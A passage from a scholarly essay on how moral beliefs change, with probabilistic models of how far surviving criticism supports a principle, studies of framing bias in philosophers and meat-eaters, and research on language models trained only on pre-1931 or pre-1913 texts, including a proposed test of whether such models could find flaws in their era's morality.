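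Anderson (2014), in *Interview by Simon Cushing*, attributes the change in attitudes toward homosexuality to gay people coming out to relatives and colleagues who already trusted them. She and Cushing recall Lewis Powell, the Supreme Court justice who told a clerk he knew no gay people, unaware that the clerk was gay. Powell cast the deciding vote to uphold Georgia's sodomy law in 1986. In a 2013 Pew Research Center poll, about a third of those who had changed their minds to support same-sex marriage said it was because they knew someone gay, and a quarter said they had grown older or thought about it more. But people may not know why they changed their minds, and gay people may come out mainly to those they expect to be tolerant. A 2018 study by Daniel DellaPosta addressed part of this problem by using data that followed the same respondents from 2006 to 2010. Those who had a gay acquaintance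 at the start became more supportive of same-sex marriage than similar people who did not.

The share of Americans who thought extramarital sex "not wrong at all" fell from 4% in 1973 to 1% in 2012, so Americans did not simply become more permissive about sex. We would expect this if people had come to care whether an act wrongs somebody. That was Bentham's test, though very few people can have got it from him. Attitudes have also moved in both directions. Gallup found that the share of Americans who call gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2022 to 64% in 2023.

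### What would count for and against each account

Several of these accounts can be true at once, because they partly answer different questions. For example, Pleasants explains when condemnation can succeed, and Appiah explains why people act on a belief they already hold. Each account still predicts some findings and not others.

| Account | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
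| Anderson: resistance and experience correct bias | Opinion shifts earlier where the oppressed resist openly than in similar places where they cannot | Powerful people change their minds with nobody resisting them |
| Pleasants: people need a workable alternative | Condemnation spreads soon after a substitute appears, and last among those who depend most on the practice | People abolish a practice they still believe they cannot do without |
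| Appiah: honour changes behaviour | The arguments stay the same, and the practice ends when it becomes shameful | People give up a practice that still brings them respect |
| Moody-Adams: people choose not to know | Letters and rules show people avoiding facts within easy reach | People who inquired freely and carefully still saw nothing wrong |
| Mills: a racial order maintains ignorance | Errors follow the racial order and fade as it weakens | The same errors are as common where no racial order exists |
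| Huemer, Singer and Crawford: reasoning matters | Unconnected societies reach the same conclusion, and people with little at stake change after hearing the argument | Agreement spreads only with conquest, trade or prestige |
| Burke and Hayek: lasting rules carry knowledge | Societies that drop a rule suffer harms its critics did not foresee | A rule lasts only where people enforce it, and societies that drop it do well |

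## How much survival should raise confidence

Several of these accounts imply that good objections had little chance of success. If slaveholders could explain away any argument, or if critics shared the false beliefs of the people they criticised, a principle could survive criticism even if it was wrong. How much survival counts in a principle's favour depends on how likely critics would have been to overturn it if it were wrong. The short calculation below makes this precise, using illustrative numbers because nobody has measured the real ones for any historical principle.

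### A formula for survival

Let p be the probability that a principle is true, as judged before learning how it fared with critics. Suppose n critics then examine it, and learned people still accept it. Let q be the chance that any one critic finds a telling counterexample to a false principle and gets others to accept it. Let s be the chance that a shared assumption prevents all the critics from doing this.

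1. Assume for now that a sound principle always survives. The probability that the principle is sound and survives is then p.
2. An unsound principle can survive in two ways. With probability s, a shared assumption stops every critic. Otherwise each critic has to fail separately, and if they are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.
3. So the probability that the principle is unsound and survives is (1 − p)(s + (1 − s)(1 − q)ⁿ).
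4. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that a surviving principle is sound is the first of these probabilities divided by the sum of the two:

p / [p + (1 − p)(s + (1 − s)(1 − q)ⁿ)]

Suppose we start out 50% confident that the principle is sound, and each critic has a 10% chance of refuting it if it is unsound. If the critics share no assumption that hides the flaw, an unsound principle has about one chance in 200 of surviving fifty of them, so survival raises our confidence to 99.5%. The critics don't have to be especially good for survival to count this much. People who say that a principle has stood the test of time seem to have something like this in mind.

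Now suppose there is a 30% chance that everyone shares a blocking assumption. Confidence then rises to only 77%, whether there are fifty critics or five hundred.

Extra critics stop helping because they make it less likely only that everyone misses the flaw separately. If a shared assumption stopped the first fifty from finding it, it stops the next 450 as well. So confidence can never rise above p / [p + (1 − p)s], and survival can multiply the odds that a principle is sound by at most 1/s, which is about 3.3 here. Someone who started out 10% confident that the principle was sound could reach at most 27%. Someone starting at 50% could reach 95% only if they put the chance of a blocking assumption at about 5% or less.

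The same limit appears in later work on a theorem that Condorcet, a mathematician who wrote against slavery, published in 1785. He proved that if voters err independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and in a huge group it is almost infallible. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that a majority of 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time would almost never be wrong. They find this unbelievable and blame the assumption that voters err independently. Their example is a government that asks its economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. Even if the economists never speak to one another, they will tend to be wrong together if they all read the same misleading figures about banks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*,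 under a more realistic theorem the group's reliability levels off at roughly the probability that the shared evidence and influences point towards the truth.

The scholastics were in the same position as the economists. They all valued a sum of money the same no matter when it was paid, so agreement from a thousand more theologians with the same training would have added little reason for confidence.

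### The effective number of critics

Critics' errors can also be related without one assumption stopping everybody. Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem. Fifty people from one village tend to give similar answers, so interviewing them reveals less about a country than interviewing fifty people from all over it. Applied to critics, the formula gives the effective number of independent ones:

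n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between the errors of any two critics. If r is 0, fifty critics count as fifty independent critics, and if r is 1, they count as one. If r is 0.1, fifty critics count as about eight and a half, and five hundred count as fewer than ten. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, or ten here, no matter how many critics are added. No one can now measure r for medieval theologians, though researchers have measured it for AI models.

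The effective number is only a rough guide to survival, because statisticians devised the formula for averages, whereas a principle survives only if every critic fails. In the example with a 30% chance of a blocking assumption, the correlation between two critics' failures is only about 0.03. Putting that figure into the formula gives 89% confidence in a principle that has survived five hundred critics, but the correct figure is 77%. Each critic would probably fail even without the blocking assumption, so comparing critics in pairs barely reveals it. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that critics don't share an assumption that would stop them all.

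### Finding a counterexample and getting it accepted

q is the chance that a critic both finds a telling case and persuades other people that it is one. Suppose the chance of finding a case is still 0.1, but learned people accept only one such case in twenty. Then q is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005, and surviving fifty critics with no shared assumption raises confidence in a principle from 50% to only 56%.

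More critics can make up for a low rate of acceptance, though not for a blocking assumption. It takes about 1,050 critics to reach the 99.5% that fifty gave before. Missed counterexamples are failures at the first step, and dismissed ones are failures at the second. Unheeded counterexamples fall outside the formula because only the practice survives them, not the principle. For example, the slave trade's continuation after 1686 doesn't show that its defenders had answered Jaca and Moirans.

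| Assumptions, starting from 50% | After 50 critics | After 500 critics |
|---|---|---|
| Each critic has a 10% chance of success, and no assumption blocks them | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| The same, with a 30% chance of a blocking assumption | 77% | 77% |
| Critics find cases 10% of the time, others accept 5% of those, and no assumption blocks them | 56% | 92% |
| The same, with a 30% chance of a blocking assumption | 54% | 74% |

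Learned people can often reject nineteen telling cases out of twenty without making a mistake in logic. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist, explained why in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). Newton's followers held that light consists of particles, and they predicted that it would travel faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault's experiment showed that it travels more slowly. Duhem pointed out that the prediction depended on a group of hypotheses, including some about how water acts on the particles. The experiment showed that something in the group was false, but not which part.

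People also need other beliefs to apply a moral principle to a case. Aristotle's theory condemns the enslavement of a capable steward only if the steward really has the power to deliberate, and Hume's claim conflicts with Francis Williams's verses only if the verses show real learning. Both men kept the principle and gave up the other belief. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi has argued, against common opinion in his field, that counterexamples do not conclusively refute philosophical theories. Duhem thought that physicists use good sense, which logic cannot supply, to choose which hypothesis to drop. But people who share an assumption probably share much of their good sense, so they will tend to protect the same belief.

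### If sound principles can also fall

The formula assumed that a sound principle always survives, but critics sometimes persuade people to give up a true one. Suppose each critic has a 1% chance of bringing down a sound principle and a 10% chance of bringing down an unsound one. If nothing blocks the critics, the chance that a principle is sound after surviving fifty of them hardly changes, at 99%. The chance that a rejected principle is sound changes more, from zero to 28%, so rejection alone does not prove that a principle was false.

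Adding a 30% chance of a blocking assumption that protects sound and unsound principles alike makes confidence rise and then fall. It peaks at 71% after about 34 critics, and after five hundred it is back to about 50%, where it started. With that many critics, somebody should have persuaded people to drop even a sound principle, if only with a bad argument. Their failure suggests that a blocking assumption kept them from threatening the principle at all.

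Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police line-ups. They used experiments in which witnesses picked out the culprit 52% of the time, and they estimated that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect 13% of the time. If 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can make his guilt 95% certain. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three, because honest witnesses with imperfect memories would seldom all agree. Gunn and colleagues also cite a rule in the Talmud that if the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, unanimously condemned a man to death, he went free.

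Complete agreement on a moral principle is a reason to be wary. The principle may be better supported if its critics persuaded some able people than if they never persuaded anyone.

### Severe tests

Karl Popper held that scientists should try to refute their theories, and that a theory gains what he called corroboration only by passing severe tests, which it would probably fail if it were false. He denied that corroboration makes a theory more probable. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, gives a more exact account of severe testing in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996). On her view, a claim passes a severe test only if the test would very probably have exposed an error in the claim, had there been one.

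Here, the severity of criticism is the chance that an unsound principle would have been rejected. It is 99.5% in the first example, 70% with the blocking assumption, and 22% when people accept only one telling case in twenty. Severity does not depend on the starting probability p, which two people could dispute forever, and Mayo rejects such starting probabilities for most scientific purposes. But it does depend on s, because anyone who calls a test severe still has to judge how likely it is that the testers shared a blind spot.

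A principle's age is a poor guide to how severely people have tested it. The debate at Valladolid tested the claim that the Indians were natural slaves quite severely, because Las Casas knew the Indies and wanted the claim to fail. But he accepted that a conqueror may enslave captives taken in a just war, so the debate did not test that claim.

### Objections nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have a blind spot of this kind. They have repeatedly accepted a theory as the only good explanation of the evidence, and later scientists have then thought of another that explained it equally well. Darwin, for example, thought that parents' bodies produce the material that makes their children resemble them, and he seems never to have considered that parent and child might both grow from the same inherited stock. Stanford infers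 that present theories probably have such rivals too. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, report several criticisms, including Juha Saatsi's doubt that this argument is as new as Stanford thinks.

In *The Problem of Unconceived Objections*, Mizrahi applies Stanford's argument to philosophy. He argues that because philosophers have typically failed to foresee serious objections to their favourite theories, there are probably serious objections to present theories that nobody has thought of. He concludes that answering objections gives a theory no support, and compares it to drawing balls from an urn that holds one red ball and a hundred blue ones. Replacing a blue ball with another blue one doesn't make the red one easier to draw, and a new objection likewise replaces each one that is answered.

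The comparison would work if we knew that a further serious objection always existed, but then we would already have reason to reject the theory. If we only think such an objection is likely, a long and capable search that finds none should make us think it less likely. Mizrahi's argument is stronger when applied to an author who chooses which objections to answer. Such an author is in a poor position to find the objection that would refute him. Even Aquinas, who stated objections better than most of his critics could, could include only those he had thought of.

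*The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) reaches a more hopeful result. It proves that failing to find an alternative to a theory can be a good reason to trust it. Physicists trusted the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles have mass, for decades before they could test it directly, partly because nobody had found another account that fitted the data. The proof mainly assumes that the more rival theories there are, the more likely scientists are to find one, and the less likely their existing theory is to be right. Failing to find a rival then suggests that there are few, which makes the existing theory more probable. The result holds even for someone who suspects that the number of rivals is infinite, as long as she isn't certain of it.

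The theorem shows which way confidence should move, but not how far. Dawid and colleagues point out that failing to find a rival also supports another explanation, that the problem is too hard for the people working on it. The same is true in the formula for survival. With fifty critics and a 30% chance of a blocking assumption, survival raises the probability that the principle is sound from 50% to 77%, and the probability that a blocking assumption is at work from 30% to 46%. Both rise by a factor of about 1.5 because either one would have guaranteed survival.

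Scientists can partly tell these explanations apart by looking at how similar theories have done when tested. In *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, a later reply to a critic, Dawid argues that the no-alternatives argument can provide significant support under assumptions that are plausible in a successful field of research. The original paper concedes that philosophy has no such record of tests. Moral philosophers in 1500 had no independent successes to cite, so they could not tell from the lack of a good objection to slavery whether slavery was right or its critics had failed to find one.

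### Whether present morality also contains grave errors

If past societies had blind spots that their critics shared, it is natural to ask about our own. The philosopher Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that people in liberal Western countries are probably taking part in some grave wrong without knowing it. By a moral catastrophe he means serious wrongdoing on a large scale for which many members of a society share responsibility. His first argument is inductive:

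1. Almost every other society has committed such wrongs, and many of the people responsible sincerely thought they were doing right.
2. We are in much the same position as they were, confident in our values and unable to see what we have missed.
3. So we are probably committing such wrongs too.

Williams considers whether our generation might be the first to get everything right. He says the Romans congratulated themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice. That was real progress, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. He adds that the first generation with no grave errors will most likely have parents who had almost none, but his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

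Williams's second argument rests on probability rather than history. Suppose someone is 95% sure of each of fifteen independent claims, such as that prisons, abortion law and the treatment of the world's poor involve no moral catastrophe. The probability that all fifteen are true is 0.95^15, or about 46%. Williams thinks even this is too high, because some of the possible errors exclude each other. For example, we can't punish criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all fifteen errors excluded one another, the chance of having avoided every one would be only 25%. However, beliefs that rest on the same assumptions tend to be right or wrong together, which raises both the chance of having made no errors and the chance of having made several.

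Both arguments concern whole societies, so they support much weaker conclusions about any single principle. If a society holds a hundred independent principles, each 98% likely to be sound, it has an 87% chance of holding at least one unsound principle, even though nearly all of them are sound. So even if a fair sample of history showed that almost every society had erred gravely, most long-lived principles could still be sound.

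Since nobody knows where the error is, Williams recommends preparing to find and correct it by speeding up intellectual progress and keeping institutions flexible. He cites the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 but too few states ratified, as an example of what to avoid. It would have barred the federal government from ever abolishing slavery and prevented later amendments on the subject.

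One reply to the inductive argument is that moral inquiry has improved. Nobody in Britain now risks the pillory for printing what Thomas Cannon printed, and far more people can read and answer one another. These changes should raise the chance that a critic finds a strong argument and that others accept it. However, they may not remove an assumption that everyone shares, and it is hard to show that present beliefs come from a better source than past ones. Philosophers often blame past errors on class interest, selfishness and religion. Smyth replies in *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error* that the same forces shaped modern egalitarian beliefs, which descend partly from the doctrine that all souls are equal before God and partly from ordinary people's fear of tyrants. He also doubts that past people were only mistaken about the facts, since the factual claims they made were often excuses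 for what they already felt. Smyth may underrate how much free criticism can correct a belief whatever its source, but he is right that pointing to bad influences on our ancestors is not enough to show that our own beliefs have a better source.

Another reply, which addresses the worry about shared assumptions more directly, is that critics are now more varied. If two traditions each have a 30% chance of a blocking assumption, independently of each other, the chance that both are blocked is 9%. With enough critics in each, confidence can then reach 92%, whereas multiplying the critics in a single tradition by ten left it at 77%. But the critics have to differ in what they take for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when people pool their sources in discussion, each person draws on a wider range but the group becomes more alike. Women and men from five continents who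 took the same degree may have fewer independent assumptions than their backgrounds suggest.

The most philosophical reply is that the argument undermines itself. We know that past societies were gravely wrong only by relying on our present moral judgments. If the conclusion makes us distrust those judgments, we have less reason to accept the premise. Williams sets part of this problem aside by addressing only moral realists. A reader of a LessWrong post that shares its title with his paper, *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, raised that part, objecting that we can judge a society only from some point outside it and that no such point is the true one.

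A moral realist can restate the argument so that it depends less on present judgments. Societies have disagreed about whether one person may own another. If slavery was wrong, most past societies were badly mistaken, and if it was not, we are mistaken in condemning it. Either way, whole societies can be confident and wrong about a serious matter. This version proves less, because wrongly condemning a practice is not usually a catastrophe on the scale of slavery.

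The induction gives more reason to distrust some present judgments than others. The judgment that slavery is wrong has faced opponents who stood to lose fortunes if people accepted it, and former slaves have supported it. The induction is a much better reason to doubt a practice that hardly anyone has questioned.

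## Whether people and models see past the assumptions that formed them

Nobody can now measure how often medieval critics overlooked a case that counted against a principle, or how likely they were to share an assumption that kept them all from seeing the problem. But psychologists can study living people, and have tested whether training and reflection help them judge a moral case on its merits, and whether they change their view of the facts when the facts become inconvenient.

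### Philosophers and the order of cases

In a pair of thought experiments, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the first, called Switch, someone can divert the boxcar onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, called Push, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the boxcar's path. Many people approve of diverting the boxcar but not of pushing the man. Some philosophers justify this difference with the doctrine of double effect, according to which killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them.

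In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave pairs of cases like these in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. People who read Push first were more likely to judge the two acts alike, and the order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. It also affected which principle the philosophers later accepted. The doctrine of double effect was endorsed by 62% of those who had read Switch first and 46% of those who had read Push first. The philosophers seem to have fitted a principle to their judgments, as reflective equilibrium recommends, but those judgments depended partly on which case they read first.

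*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) then tested whether any level of expertise would reduce the effect. The researchers recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Some read a variant of Push in which a lever drops the man through a trapdoor. Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. They took about twice as long, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. Overall, 24% rated Push and Switch alike when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first. Order had no less effect on philosophers who knew the cases, claimed expertise on them or said they already had a stable opinion. Among the 99 professors who specialised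 in ethics, the shares were 26% and 56%, counting both variants of Push.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested the effect of wording. Suppose a disease will kill 800 people unless a government acts. One programme will save 200 of them, and another has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone but will otherwise save nobody. Some participants read how many people each programme would save, and others read how many would die. In cases of this kind, philosophers chose the gamble 32% of the time when they read about people saved and 79% when they read about deaths. Other academics chose it 43% and 83% of the time. The effect also appeared among people who knew these puzzles, who should realise that the numbers are exact. This counts against the defence that participants took "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the safer programme more attractive.

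The earlier effect on support for the doctrine of double effect did not recur, as 59% of philosophers endorsed it after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second. The choice of cases did influence their views on another principle. Asked whether harming one person to help several is better or worse if done face to face, 32% of those who had read about the trapdoor said better, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. So there is good evidence that order and wording affect philosophers' judgments about cases, and weaker evidence that they affect the principles philosophers accept.

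Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports a later preregistered test of five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. Overall, framing affected both groups, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. When the effects were tested separately, only the contrast between lives saved and lives lost clearly affected the philosophers. Laypeople, but not philosophers, also responded to the wording of a case in which a man can divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. This may be a real advantage for the philosophers, but the result for laypeople would not be statistically significant after a correction for testing five effects.

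Order effects threaten the test of time less than they seem to. Different critics meet cases in different orders, so the resulting errors are partly independent, and many critics would tend to correct one another. Order also had more influence on the less settled judgment, moving the average rating of Switch by a full point on a seven-point scale but that of Push by only about a third of a point.

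Wording is more dangerous, because a whole tradition can use the same words. Roman jurists and Grotius described enslaving a captive as sparing his life, and generations of students learned about the practice in those terms. Bodin called it the charity of pirates. If trained philosophers choose differently when they read about lives saved instead of lives lost, the language of sparing a life may have persuaded people as much as the argument did. No experiment has tested this, but one easily could.

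### Eating meat and judging animals

Porphyry suggested that greed for meat makes animals seem irrational to the people who eat them. The psychologist Brock Bastian and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012). In their first study, people rated 32 animals and tended to attribute less of a mind to the ones they considered more suitable for eating (a correlation of about −0.4). This alone proves little, because people may prefer to eat animals that have less of a mind.

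The second study addressed that possibility. Meat-eaters rated the mental capacities of a cow and a sheep after reading that one would live on pasture and the other would be slaughtered for food. They gave lower ratings to whichever animal was going to slaughter. In the third study, 128 people rated an animal's mind, later wrote about how meat is produced while expecting to taste either meat or fruit, and then rated the animal again. Those who expected meat lowered their ratings, although they had learned nothing new about the animal.

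Jacobs and colleagues repeated the first two studies in 2024 with about a thousand people and found almost the same correlation and a somewhat smaller effect of mentioning slaughter. They did not repeat the third, which comes closest to Porphyry's suggestion. An earlier experiment by some of the original researchers supports that suggestion indirectly, because people who had just eaten dried beef expressed less moral concern for animals than people who had just eaten nuts.

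The meat-eaters in these studies could keep the moral principle that what happens to a creature with a mind matters, while judging that the animal in question had less of a mind. Hume similarly kept his generalisation by deciding that Francis Williams's learning was not real. The bias probably does not cancel out as order effects might, because nearly everyone in a meat-eating society has the same reason to be biased in the same direction. Still, the effects are moderate, and such societies include vegetarians, who do not have that reason.

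### Teaching students the argument

Bastian's experiments show that a motive can protect a practice. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Brad Cokelet and Peter Singer studied whether argument can overcome such a motive. They divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes into two groups. One group read a philosopher's case against eating meat, and the other read about giving to charity. The students could also watch a related video, and they then discussed their topic with a teaching assistant for fifty minutes.

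In a later questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, against 29% of the others. The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% among those who had studied meat, while it stayed at 52% among the others. Receipts are much better evidence than students' own reports, since students may say what they think a teacher wants to hear. However, students who skipped meat on campus could have eaten it at home.

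The same researchers then studied 730 students, who all read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism. Half of them also watched footage of factory farms. Opinion moved about as far without the footage as with it, which suggests that shocking pictures were not what changed the students' minds. In a separate trial by Andrew Jalil and colleagues, students who heard a single talk on how meat affects health and the climate bought about 9% less meat over the next three years. This shows that information can change what people eat, but it is little evidence about the moral argument because the talk was not mainly about animals.

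Professors of ethics are a less encouraging case. In a survey of American professors that Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust reported in 2014, 60% of ethicists thought it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet the ethicists were not clearly less likely to have eaten it at their last evening meal.

The students did better than Anderson's slaveholders, whom argument seems to have influenced very little. But giving up meat is a far smaller sacrifice for a student than giving up a plantation was for its owner. The students also did not have to think of the objection themselves. A teacher presented it to them, two centuries after Primatt and Bentham had published it, so the class tested only whether people accept a strong objection once they hear it.

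### Models that have read only old books

Psychologists cannot recruit people who grew up in 1700, so some researchers hope that language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can partly stand in for them. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* that the simplest approach, telling a current model to answer as if it lived in the past, works badly. They asked GPT-4o questions that writers around 1910 had answered, and expert readers judged only 64% of its answers plausible for the period. Up to a fifth of the models' answers contained giveaways, such as a remark that something was not yet known in 1914. Further training on about 200 period passages raised a smaller model's share of plausible answers to 80%. But when readers had to pick the authentic passage out of four, they chose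 the real one 56% of the time and that model's version 30%.

The alternative is an old-text model, a language model trained only on writing from before a set date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, built one with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The resulting model could continue a text but not hold a conversation, so they taught it to converse using questions and answers made from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides.

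Levine and colleagues then had one current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade talkie's replies during further training, and another, Claude Opus 4.6, hold practice conversations with it. The researchers admit that this shapes talkie's behaviour in anachronistic ways. After this process, an earlier version answered in the numbered lists that are common in modern chatbots' replies. A modern grader might pass on some of its moral views in the same way.

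Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried harder to keep out modern influence. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on about 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's library. To teach it to answer questions, they used only answers in which almost every word, apart from common words such as "the", came from a particular old passage. Modern models still wrote or helped to select some of the questions.

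Later knowledge still got into both models. Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. TypewriterLM gave a date in 1918 for the founding of Czechoslovakia, and an early version described the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced these answers to library records that date later issues of a periodical by the year of its first issue. The *Journal of the House of Representatives* began in 1789, so a volume that looks back on the civil rights movement was treated as an eighteenth-century text.

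Such leaks look rare. In a test on historical events, the better-informed version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and other correct details for only 0.1% of events after 1913. But it did so for only 6% of events before 1913, so the low score on later events partly reflects poor recall of events in general. Luo and colleagues also warn that later social values may have leaked in undetected by their tests. That would be the most damaging leak for the study of moral principles, because a few stray pages from the 1960s on racial equality could make a model appear to have reached the objection independently, and this would be harder to notice than a wrong date.

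### What a model from 1930 says is wrong

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, compared talkie's moral verdicts with those of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model released in 2026. They turned old survey questions into unfinished sentences, which each model had to complete with a verdict and a reason. One was about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could already support the household. They collected 25 answers to each question from each model and generally treated the most common verdict as that model's position.

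The twelve questions included interracial marriage, married women's work, contraception, abortion, the death penalty and sex between people of the same sex. The two models gave opposing answers to ten of them. Talkie's selected answer on interracial marriage was that it is unsuccessful because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". Talkie also answered that spanking a misbehaving child is justifiable, though the answers on spanking and on euthanasia were not all on the same side.

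Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested questions, and drew four of the twelve from a list ranked by how much public opinion had moved, so the ten disagreements between GPT-5.5 and talkie don't measure how far morality changed in a century. GPT-5.5 also declined to take a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so the researchers allowed it only two possible verdicts. Some of its disagreements with talkie may therefore be firmer than others.

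It is also uncertain how well talkie represents opinion in 1930. On the eight questions taken from early Gallup polls, talkie agreed with the majority in the oldest available poll five times. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 36% of the time. The comparison may understate how well talkie represents 1930, because Gallup began polling in 1935 and did not ask some of these questions until the 1960s, when opinion may have changed. Books and newspapers also overrepresent people with the education and connections to publish, whereas pollsters asked the public.

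Even so, a model's verdicts probably do largely follow its texts. Other models trained on old texts support this. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes two models trained on Polish writing from before 1918. Given the words "The Jewish question in Galicia", both continued with an antisemitic newspaper column, and the larger one made up population figures to support it. Given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the larger model produced a birth notice. These are only a few samples, but in them the prejudice depended on the topic. GPT-5.5 differs from talkie in much more than the age of its training text, so a cleaner test would compare talkie with a model that Levine and colleagues built to the same design but trained on modern web pages.

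The verdicts leave open whether talkie could argue its way to a different view, because Yakura and colleagues asked only for a one-word judgment and a reason of at most twelve words. Most people's first answers also come from their upbringing. Bentham still wrote of "abominations" while refuting the reasons for punishing them, so a one-word questionnaire might have recorded only his disgust.

Talkie may have some of what it needs to make such an argument. Yakura and colleagues, who mainly wanted to know how talking to the past affects people, had 240 British and American adults talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5. Those who got talkie often pointed out that it endorsed equality in the abstract and then denied it to particular groups. Locke was open to the same complaint when he ruled out hereditary slavery but said nothing about the children on plantations. The researchers do not say whether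 talkie ever changed its verdict when a participant pressed the point.

The conversations changed how people saw the past more than how they saw themselves. Participants rated how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good at 5.5 out of 7 before talking to talkie, and at 4.7 afterwards. But they were not clearly more likely than people who had talked to GPT-5.5 to say that they had reconsidered their own values. One participant wondered which present beliefs future generations would find shocking. The finding suggests that noticing the assumptions of people in the past does not by itself reveal one's own, although the whole session lasted only about twenty minutes, which may be too short to expect more.

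### A test nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have asked an old-text model to find fault with the morality of its own time. Levine and colleagues propose something similar for science and technology, which is to see whether a model can arrive at inventions made after its cutoff, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity. The moral version could go like this:

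1. Choose principles that learned people accepted at the model's cutoff date, including some that people have since rejected and some that still stand. List in advance the counterexamples that later critics came to accept.
2. Search the training texts for these counterexamples, and drop any that already appear there.
3. Ask the model many times for cases in which each principle gives a wrong verdict, without hinting at which principles later fell.
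4. Have judges who do not know where a case came from decide whether it matches one on the list.
5. Separately, show the model the listed cases and ask whether they refute the principle.

The third step would show which counterexamples the model misses, and the fifth would show which ones it dismisses. The test includes principles that still stand because otherwise a model that objected to everything would score well. Running the same questions on talkie's modern twin would show how much training on later texts helps. Current models can search for counterexamples too, but they were trained on the debates that settled these questions, so they may only be recalling the answers.

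If a model produced the later objections from nothing but the writing of the period, then that writing contained what a critic needed, and the critics' silence would need another explanation, such as danger or self-interest. Failure would be harder to interpret, because models trained on old text are weak at composing anything. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Old-text models did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the authentic answer, but fell well behind commercial models when they had to write their own answers. A model might therefore miss the case against a principle only because it cannot write a coherent page of argument.

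A problem from outside ethics could help separate these explanations. Philosophers long discussed the idea that knowledge is justified true belief, and in 1963 Edmund Gettier refuted it with two short counterexamples. Nobody's income or habits depended on that definition. If a model could find cases like Gettier's but none against the morality of its day, weak reasoning would be a poor explanation of the difference. The second step would matter even here, since Bertrand Russell had published a very similar case in 1912.

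The scoring gives models credit for agreeing with later critics, who may be wrong, and better models would not fix this limitation. The most valuable result would be a sound objection that nobody has yet accepted, but a model that found one would get no credit.

Slavery is the clearest moral error of the past, but also the hardest to test. A corpus that runs to 1913 contains abolitionist writing, so a model trained on it could repeat Equiano or Wesley without working out anything itself. The corpus would have to end before antislavery writing became common in English, perhaps around 1680. The largest collection of transcribed English books from before 1700 holds about 60,000 texts and something over a billion words, a small fraction of what TypewriterLM was trained on. It would still include an English translation of Bodin, whose passages on slavery the researchers would have to remove. A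 good test might be whether the model comes up with the case of the enslaved brother and the free one, which the ancient critics seem to have missed.

Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, shows how hard it can be to keep later writing out of a small, old corpus. He trained a model on about 1.3 billion characters of Chinese, trying to use only works composed before 1840. In his first attempt, a program dated books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines. It assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. After he had redated and cleaned everything, a check still found at least four later books and a medical classic with 2,741 editor's notes from 1924. Editions of Aristotle or Las Casas would pose a similar risk, because a modern editor's introduction may well explain what is wrong with slavery.

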